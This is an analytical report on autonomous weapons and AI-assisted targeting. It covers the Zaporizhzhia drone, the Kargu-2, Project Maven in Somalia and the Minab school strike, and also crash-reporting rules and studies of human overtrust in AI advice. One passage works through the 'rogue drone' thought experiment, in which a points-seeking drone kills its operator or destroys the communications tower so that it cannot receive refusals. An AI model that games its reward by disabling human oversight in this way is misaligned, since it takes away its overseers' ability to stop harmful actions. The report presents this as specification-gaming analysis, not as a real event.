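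Under the definition used here, the crash was probably a decision failure, because the drone's own software appears to have flown it into the wall, whether it was looking for a tank or following a fixed route. But the deaths also resulted from an intended attack, so it would be a mistake to count them with accidents in mines and on highways.

### Was it the first?

Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That wording does not rule out earlier deaths among soldiers, or earlier deaths caused by other countries' weapons. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also limits the claim to deaths that Russia inflicted.

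In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones on the battlefield about two years earlier. According to *Line Crossed?* (2026) in Small Wars Journal, ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed the story, but *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in the same journal in August, still included the qualifier "if confirmed". A manufacturer has firsthand knowledge but also a product to sell, and there seems to be no public wreckage, video or code. If the account is true, those drones had far more freedom than the one in Zaporizhzhia, which was sent to a particular gas station.

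Ukraine has continued such work. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defense minister, said its forces were testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

Within weeks of the news from Zaporizhzhia, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said he was "horrified" and joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026).

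### The Kargu-2 in Libya

For several years the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, was the best-known candidate for the first weapon to kill autonomously. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting from the previous year, when forces loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar were retreating from around Tripoli. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down their convoys and soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

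The panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, or name anyone killed by one, though much of the later press coverage said a robot had killed a person on its own. The "or" is important too, because people pilot the larger combat aircraft, which could have caused any or all of the deaths. Even if the Kargu-2 can attack without a data link, which the manufacturer disputes, that doesn't establish that anybody used it that way.

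The claim about Libya is weaker than the one about Zaporizhzhia. Wreckage of a Kargu-2 would prove that the drone was in Libya, but not that it picked its own target, because a pilot can also operate a Kargu-2 and its antenna and computer would look the same either way. The Molniya could not receive a pilot's radio commands. The Ukrainian investigators also have a date, a place, three named victims and, by their account, the code. The panel may still have been right about Libya. It had sources it did not publish, and autonomous attacks leave few traces, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence that none happened there.

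### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The US Air Force story came from a talk in May 2023 and involved no actual drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was speaking at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the refusals.

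The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, but that he considered the outcome plausible.

The reasoning behind the thought experiment is sound. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth ten points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points. If it kills the operator and then destroys every site, it earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that to 50, which makes obeying the better choice. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower instead, which carries no penalty. This is the failure of specification described earlier. For the problem to arise, the software must also be able to attack its own side, work out that doing so would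 stop the refusals, and keep scoring points without permission. A sensible designer would allow none of these, and a rule that gives no points for unapproved strikes would remove the drone's reason to silence the operator.

The story of Hamilton's drone is more memorable than most real AI accidents, but it should not appear in any list of them because it was a thought experiment. A thought experiment can help engineers identify a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger has occurred.

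## AI-assisted targeting and civilian deaths in US strikes

Once the Zaporizhzhia drone was in the air, no one could check its choice of target. In AI-assisted targeting, by contrast, software detects or proposes targets, and people approve each one before an attack and are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. When they miss one and someone is killed, it is hard to tell whether the software's error or theirs caused the death. The US military also rarely discloses which of its strikes involved AI.

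The debate over AI-assisted targeting focuses mainly on two cases. Civilian deaths in Somalia rose after the US military introduced an AI program called Project Maven there in 2017. In February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

### From drone video to a strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn* that the program's two main parts are a set of learned models that recognize objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, radar, satellite images and written reports on a single screen.

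In a typical strike, a drone circles over a road and sends back video. Software draws boxes around vehicles and people and labels them. An analyst watches the marked video, decides what the objects are and what the people are doing, and compares this with other intelligence, such as intercepted phone calls. Targeting staff then work out the target's exact location, check it against a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, and estimate how many civilians the weapon would endanger. A commander then approves or refuses the strike.

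False detections usually occur when the software labels the video. For example, it might label a farmer's pickup carrying irrigation pipes as a truck with a heavy machine gun. The analyst has the best chance of catching the error, by following the pickup until someone unloads the pipes. The targeting staff may also catch it if they ask why a gun truck is outside a clinic. The commander makes the final decision but usually has less information, because he sees a summary and a few still images, and the summary may describe a "possible machine gun" as a machine gun.

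The software can also detect an object correctly while people misjudge what it is. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven made no error in detecting a vehicle, but without that detection the helicopters might never have attacked it.

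Project Maven's early models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's book on the program, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These percentages don't show how many of the errors were missed targets and how many were false alarms.

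### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 10,000 different vehicles in a rural district, and 20 of them belong to militants. The software flags 90 percent of the militants' vehicles and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

- Correct alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
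- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are correct: 18/218 ≈ 8 percent

The detector correctly classifies about 98 percent of all the vehicles, a figure its maker could honestly advertise, but eleven of every twelve alarms it raises are false.

In general, if b is the share of vehicles that are real targets (the base rate), s the share of real targets that the software flags, and f the share of other vehicles that it flags by mistake, then

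P(target | alarm) = bs / (bs + f(1 − b))

On a front line where half the vehicles are military, b is 0.5 and the same detector raises 4,500 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 98 percent of its alarms are correct. A test on a battlefield full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform in a country where nearly every truck belongs to a farmer or trader. To make even half the alarms correct in the rural district, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.18 percent.

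The analyst can improve these numbers a great deal. If she recognizes all 18 real targets and rejects 95 percent of the false alarms, only 10 innocent vehicles remain on the list, though they still make up more than a third of it. If she has to hurry and rejects only half of the false alarms, 100 innocent vehicles remain with the 18 real targets.

Even the careful analyst's figures are probably optimistic. The software's false alarms tend to involve things that also look suspicious to a person watching the same grainy video, and experiments have found that people often go along with a machine's advice. Checking the same images again helps less than getting a different kind of evidence, such as word from a local source who knows whose truck it is.

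### The Somalia study

Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab for years. According to Manson, the military introduced the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

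The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, compared the two years before that date with the two years after it in a study published on November 18, 2026. The study covers every strike in Somalia that Airwars attributes to US forces, whether or not it used Maven, because the number of strikes that did is classified. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures; the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

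| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Airwars draws on official military statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media posts. It also uses internal military documents that journalists obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, as The Intercept (2020) reported when the group launched its Somalia database.

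The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the US military has confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimates 91 to 167.

The study's two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars's minimum estimate of 91 for nearly 19 years. The Airwars minimum includes only deaths that the military has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as at least "fair". The study therefore probably includes some weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

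### Did Maven cause the increase?

The study doesn't show that AI-assisted targeting increased civilian deaths. Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike.

The larger number has an obvious political explanation. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The number of strikes has continued to follow policy. The United States carried out 48 in Somalia during Joe Biden's presidency and at least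 207 in less than two years of Trump's second term, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). Maven existed throughout both periods, so its arrival can't explain that increase.

Looser rules could also account for the higher toll per strike without any software error, since a commander who no longer needs near certainty will accept riskier attacks. A strike in the later period, on April 1, 2018, killed a woman and a child. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that the Pentagon's investigation found the personnel involved had followed standard operating procedures.

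The two causes are even harder to separate because the new rules came into force during the "before" period, which therefore includes months under both the old and new rules. The War Horse notes that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016. A better test would compare the months just before and just after Maven's arrival, when the new rules applied throughout, but there would be few strikes to compare.

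The counts are small even over four years, at about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

Reporting of civilian deaths also changed. In April 2019, U.S. Africa Command (2019) admitted the two deaths from the previous year's strike after a review of its records, prompted partly by interest from Amnesty International and Congress. When more people investigate strikes, they find more deaths, including some that would have gone unrecorded a few years earlier. Other countries have also carried out strikes in Somalia, and Airwars' broad criteria risk counting some of these as American, according to an analysis published by Hiiraan Online. The criteria are broad, according to the same analysis, because the United States has a history of passing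 off its covert strikes as someone else's.

Shabibi names the looser rules and other factors, calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the available cases, and doesn't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in deaths. The article's subheading, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is correct. But there is also no evidence here that Maven made the average strike more dangerous, although the headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests that it did.

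Maven may still have contributed to civilian deaths in a way that a rate per strike would not show. Its purpose was to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, it would have led to more strikes and therefore more civilian deaths, even if each attack was as careful as before. To settle this, researchers would need a record of which strikes relied on Maven, so that they could compare them with similar strikes that didn't.

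The US military may have no record of which strikes used AI. One of its airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said publicly at the time that the military used computer vision to find targets for those strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. Airwars (2026) and The Independent believe this is the first time the United States has accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. A military spokesperson told them there was "no way of knowing" whether a specific strike had used AI. If that is true, the military can't learn from its own experience whether the software makes strikes safer.

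### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. After the first explosion, staff moved some pupils to a prayer room for safety. The second missile hit that part of the building.

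Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the upper limit at 168. Iranian officials first announced 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including an unborn child. News reports have given totals as high as 175.

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that American ships and submarines launch at preloaded coordinates, so this was not a drone strike and its target was set before launch. Weapons specialists identified the missile from photographs of the remnants, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the neighboring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The missiles apparently went where people had sent them, so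 the strike falls outside the definition of a decision failure used here.

People had directed the strike on the Iranian school to the wrong place. The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images showing that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, and its playground markings were visible in satellite images. Anyone who had checked the building shortly before the strike would very likely have recognized it as a school.

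### What the inquiry found

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had published none of its findings by late October 2026. The public knows of them only through unnamed officials, who told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. They also said that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

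Later leaks describe several chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a system not connected to the one used for targeting, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. The Pentagon's targeting platform also displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored these for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

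Officials have publicly admitted little. Trump said that Iran had probably hit the school. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee in May that the strike "correlated" with an American one, but he wouldn't accept responsibility and said the school was on an active base. Investigators had submitted their findings to his command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. An official said the findings had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and required further investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian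 Kids* (2026).

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and it rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had gone astray (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The leaked American account agrees that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the two accounts differ over what the people who aimed them knew or should have known. The leaks suggest that they mistook the school for a naval building. However, an attacker also has a legal duty to take feasible precautions, and checking a satellite image is surely feasible.

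### What part did AI play?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The most specific evidence about the school comes from Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review. They said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

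The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, the defense secretary's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that month that human error, not AI, was to blame. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, which is very likely true and which no report has contradicted.

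Accounts of the role of Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, also conflict. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes a link between Claude and this building. It is also unknown how Maven came to recommend the site. A learned model may have ranked it highly, or the software may have pulled it from an old list, which an ordinary database could do.

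The error was a label that people had written years earlier and never corrected. None of the leaks describes a false detection of the kind in the base-rate example. A human planner using the same records would probably have put the site on the list as well, but one who spent hours on the list might have noticed the warning about old intelligence or opened a recent image. Maven's most likely contribution was to pass on the human error faster than people could check it, with the added authority of a computer's recommendation. It is reasonable to guess from the present evidence that AI contributed, but the evidence doesn't support *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the headline that Erfan (2026) put on a newsletter about Bloomberg's findings. The Pentagon has published nothing, and overreliance on AI was only one of several causes in the leaks.

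A thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, would have strained any review. If 20 teams had checked them all that day, each target would have received about 29 minutes. Planners usually prepare the first targets of a war well in advance, so they may have had much longer. If so, haste is a poor excuse for using a record that was about ten years out of date.

AI might have prevented the strike. Software that compared every old entry in the target database with recent satellite images and local business listings would have had a good chance of flagging a walled-off building with a playground. But the military was apparently using its software mainly to produce targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems are used to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible".

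### Why a missile strike became an argument about AI

Part of the reason was timing. The strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Defense Department, so people were already asking how the military was using the company's model, as Lawfare pointed out. It was also the deadliest known mistake of a campaign in which the United States used AI to select targets on an unprecedented scale.

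The case also weakened the common reassurance that a person always makes the final decision when the military uses AI. By every account, people approved this target, and the school was hit anyway. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

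Lawfare argues that asking whether the military used AI misses the real fault, a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. This is mostly right, since the outdated record, the unread note and the missing civilian-harm review would all have been dangerous without AI. But an error rate of one bad record in a thousand does more damage when the military handles a thousand targets a day than when it handles ten. If the Pentagon speeds up target selection without speeding up the checks, more strikes like the one in Minab are likely.

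## What the cases have in common and how investigators assigned the cause

The missile strike in Minab and the TuSimple truck crash in Tucson both involved outdated information. American planners used a building record that was about ten years out of date, and the truck carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes out of date. The drone boat and the driverless mining truck also acted on information that didn't fit their surroundings. The boat followed a distance rule suited to open water while it was under tow, and the mining truck took a turn that was on the mine's map but not marked on the ground.

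| Case | Machine's action | Kind of failure | Human's part | Harm | Who investigated | Main evidence | Confidence in the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TuSimple truck, 2022 | Swerved left on an old command | Coding fault | Crew skipped a proper reboot | Damage to the truck | Company; federal truck safety agency | Company filing, leaked video, internal report | High |
| Mining truck and water cart, 2014 | Turned across the cart's path | Map didn't match the ground | Staff released an unmarked road | Minor injuries | Mine regulator | Published summary | High |
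| Drone boat, June 2025 | Drove off while under tow | Specification: rule unsuited to towing | Dock operator disabled a lock | Boat capsized, captain thrown overboard | Navy | Spokesperson's statement, book | Fairly high for the operator's mistake, moderate for the software's part |
| Drone boat, July 2025 | Ran over a stalled boat | Unknown | Unknown | No reported injuries | No published investigation | Videos, one anonymous source | Low |
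| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 | Flew into a wall and exploded | Unknown, perhaps robustness | Operators sent it to a gas station | Three civilians killed | Ukrainian military and specialists | Wreckage, stored code | High that no pilot steered it, low for why it hit the wall |
| US strikes in Somalia, from 2017 | Marked objects in drone video | None established | People approved the strikes under looser rules | At least 79 civilians killed in two years | Journalists and Airwars | Strike records that don't show where AI was used | Low for any effect of AI |
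| School in Minab, 2026 | Reportedly recommended the site | Outdated record | Staff left the record uncorrected and approved the target | More than 150 people killed | Pentagon; UN mission | Leaks, missile remnants, satellite images | Fairly high for the old record, low for AI's share |

None of the better-supported explanations involves a learned model misreading a camera image. Such errors may be rarer than people fear, but they are also harder to prove. An engineer who finds an old steering command in a log has largely identified the fault, while a misread image often leaves no such trace.

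Investigators can partly make up for this by examining several machines of the same type, as the Ukrainians did with wreckage from Zaporizhzhia and other attacks, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). But this is better evidence of how Russia designed the drones than of what one of them did on July 6.

### Which crashes companies must report

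How much anyone can learn about an accident depends heavily on who has the machine's data and who can make them hand it over. For automated vehicles on US public roads, the process usually starts with the Standing General Order, which NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has named in it, currently 106. They must report certain crashes on publicly accessible roads if the automated driving system was on at the time or at any point in the 30 seconds before. A closed mine is therefore outside the order. The deadline depends on the severity of the crash:

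- Within five days of learning of it, a company must report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag, hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or left a vehicle needing a tow.
- By the 15th of the following month, it must report other crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle was the one that did the hitting.

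A company's reporting deadline starts to run when a crash is alleged, even if the company hasn't confirmed it. The company must also count crashes in which its vehicle touched nothing but may have contributed, for example by braking in a way that sent another car into a barrier.

The 30-second window covers crashes in which a safety driver took over just before impact, as drivers often do when they see a crash coming. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 2021, the system was no longer driving at impact in about 39 percent of the crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 4 percent, mainly because most of the vehicles no longer had a safety driver.

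Only 37 of the 1,493 crashes involved heavy vehicles, mostly because there were so few of these vehicles. The order doesn't collect mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its counts, and Espeland explicitly makes no safety claims. NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it isn't a program for comparing technologies.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

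An April 2025 amendment made the order less demanding. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for certain crashes and added the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have had no crashes, and a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported unless it has different information. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

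The threshold mainly removes minor collisions in which someone else hit a stationary automated car, which is sensible because there are many of them. In the crashes that Espeland classified as backing collisions, the other vehicle hit the automated one 95 percent of the time. But an automated vehicle can also be hit because it stopped in a bad place, as the Cruise robotaxi did in the middle of an intersection. If that crash had caused only an $800 dent and no injuries, Cruise would not have to report it today.

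In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports for another three years. It had received fourteen public comments, four of them from the same person, but left the order unchanged, refusing to add near misses, fleet mileage or independent verification of the companies' reports. It argued that verification would delay the reports, which are most useful while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to seek changes.

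The refusal to collect reports of near misses seems the most harmful of these decisions. TuSimple would still have to report the Tucson crash under the current rules, because its truck hit a barrier. If the safety driver had countersteered slightly sooner and missed the barrier, the company would not have had to report the same software fault. NHTSA is right that reporting near misses would add a lot of paperwork, but it could limit the requirement to cases in which a heavy truck left its lane for no reason.

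NHTSA publishes the reports on its website every month, without personal details or anything companies may claim as confidential business information. It also checks police reports, consumer complaints and news stories for crashes that companies have left out. The description of each crash still comes from the company, so it is only indirect evidence of what the software did.

### Who can look further

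NHTSA can demand more data after a report. The federal truck safety agency, FMCSA, can fine a carrier or take it off the road, but it does not normally explain publicly why a particular truck crashed, so the end of its TuSimple investigation revealed little.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes. It can compel evidence but can't fine anyone or write regulations, and it must make its reports public. American law also keeps those reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct the investigators. But the board chooses which highway crashes to investigate, and it would be unlikely to pick one that damaged only a tire and a radar unit. Its authority over major marine accidents excludes those that involve only government vessels. That probably explains why a research boat's collision with a pleasure boat on Lake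 Erie led to a full public investigation, while the collision of two drone boats in a Navy test did not.

Mine inspectors can enter a site, take records and stop work, but the public often gets only a short summary that doesn't name the mine, as in the water cart case. After the 2019 collisions in Western Australia, the regulator stressed that people in control rooms direct the trucks and that it requires those operators to be competent and make sound decisions, according to Fully Loaded. That requirement is reasonable but limited, because even a competent operator can't see a wet road from an office in Perth.

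The US armed forces generally separate safety investigations from legal ones. A safety board tries to prevent future accidents. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military usually keeps the board's conclusions private. A command or legal investigation establishes who was responsible, and the military can publish it. The US Navy published one after the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said in February 2025. The investigation found that the collision was avoidable and that the bridge team had failed to navigate safely.

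The Navy has published nothing similar about its drone boats. The safety investigation's finding about the dock operator became public through Katrina Manson's book. The finding is probably correct, but outsiders can't check it against the boat's records.

United Nations investigators have the least power to compel anyone to provide evidence, and they can't make an army hand over its software. The Security Council's expert panels monitor sanctions, and the Human Rights Council's fact-finding missions look for violations of international law. Both usually publish their reports, but they depend on witnesses, wreckage and whatever governments choose to give them. The panel that mentioned the Kargu-2 was monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. It mainly needed to establish that the drone had reached the country, which may be why it said so little about how the drone had selected its targets.

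In nearly every case, the organization that holds the logs might be embarrassed by what they show. Truck developers keep their vehicles' data, mining companies and their suppliers keep the haulage system's, and the Navy shares the boats' data with the contractors it would have to blame. The Zaporizhzhia drone is an exception because Russia lost control of the wreckage when it crashed, but Ukraine had its own interest in the result.

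### When "human error" is a fair description

TuSimple blamed its crash on human error, and the drone boat accident in June and the collision at the mine also began with a person's mistake. The dispute is over whether an accident that began this way should be attributed to the mistake.

Comparing how easily operator error and design flaws can be reduced is more useful than asking what share of an accident was human error. Suppose an accident requires both an operator's slip, with probability p, and a design that lets the slip through, with probability q. If the two are independent, the probability of an accident is p × q. Reducing either to zero would prevent every such accident, so the operator and the design are each responsible for 100 percent of them. Better training might halve p. A software check that stops 99 slips out of 100 reduces q, and therefore the number of accidents, by 99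 percent. Operators may become less careful once they know about the check, but they would have to slip a hundred times as often to cancel the benefit.

There is still a serious case for blaming the operator. The developers of a test truck don't yet know all its faults. A company can hardly be expected to perfect its software before testing it, so it relies on a trained crew and a written procedure to keep everyone safe. If the crew ignores the procedure, the main safeguard is gone.

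I find this convincing for unknown faults only.

TuSimple required a particular restart sequence, so someone there presumably knew that engaging the system too early was dangerous. When a company knows about a hazard and can block it with a few lines of code, a written procedure is a poor substitute. TuSimple seems to have reached the same conclusion, since FreightWaves reported that it grounded its fleet and changed the software. If the crews had been the whole problem, retraining them would have been enough.

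Blaming the design can also go too far. With hindsight, an engineer can almost always think of one more check that would have prevented an accident, and every check brings its own problems. A lock that stops a drone boat from starting near other objects might also stop it from getting out of a ship's way. The fairest test is whether a competent designer would have included the check beforehand. According to the Carnegie Mellon researchers, the safeguards TuSimple lacked were common. It is less clear that drone boat developers routinely included a distance check at activation in 2025.

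It often makes more sense to attribute an accident to managers than to the operator or the programmer, because managers decide how much to rely on procedures and how much to spend on safeguards. WorkSafe WA, for example, found that road planning at the mine was inadequate. Such findings could be made about almost any accident, so a finding of "inadequate processes" is useful only if the investigator also names the missing step, such as a supervisor's confirmation that the signs were up.

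Investigators can assign more than one cause to an accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to address safety drivers' tendency to stop paying attention.

Blaming a supervisor for missing a machine's error is fair only if the supervisor could have noticed the error and had the time and means to act. The towboat captain had no means of stopping the drone, and the TuSimple driver had almost no time. If the leaks are accurate, "human error" fits the Minab strike better than either of these cases, because staff reportedly saw warnings about old intelligence and could have opened a recent satellite image. The label is misleading for a different reason in a deliberate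 attack such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, because someone chose to send the drone to a gas station.

### How often do supervisors notice errors?

Safety drivers and human approval of targets are useful safeguards only if people usually catch the machine's mistakes. *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States* (Stewart, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, describes an experiment in which people caught very few of them.

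Stewart showed 62 people four driving videos lasting about 16 minutes in total. Stewart had added yellow boxes and pictures of signs to the videos by hand, but presented them as the work of software that reads traffic signs. Stewart also included seven errors in which the "software" missed or misread a sign. Participants had to press the space bar whenever they noticed an error. On average, they caught fewer than 15 percent.

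Before the videos, some participants read that the system was very reliable and others read that it probably still had bugs. Neither this nor the timing of the errors made a significant difference to their accuracy, but the timing did affect how often they pressed the key. Those who saw the errors spread across the videos pressed it 23 times on average, and those who saw most of the errors close together pressed it 6.5 times. There were only seven errors to find, so at least 16 of the 23 presses were false alarms or repeats.

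The sample was small, and Stewart recruited it through social media and a university department. The participants were watching a screen, with no risk of a crash to keep them alert. Stewart also mentions people watching on smartphones, and it's unclear how they would have pressed a space bar. More importantly, a misread sign is much easier to overlook than a truck swerving toward a barrier, so the result is a poor estimate of how often a safety driver would notice a swerve. It is more relevant to errors that are hard to notice, such as a truck that has the wrong speed limit and will enter a construction zone too fast.

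### Advice about whether to kill

People who notice a machine's error may still trust its judgment over their own. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

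The robot gave random advice, disagreeing with participants half of the time whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 participants). They did so even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
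| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Approximate accuracy over all rounds after the advice | 63% | 53% |

The last row was calculated by assuming that accuracy stayed the same when the robot agreed, since people then almost always kept their answer. In the second experiment, a worthless adviser left people doing little better than chance.

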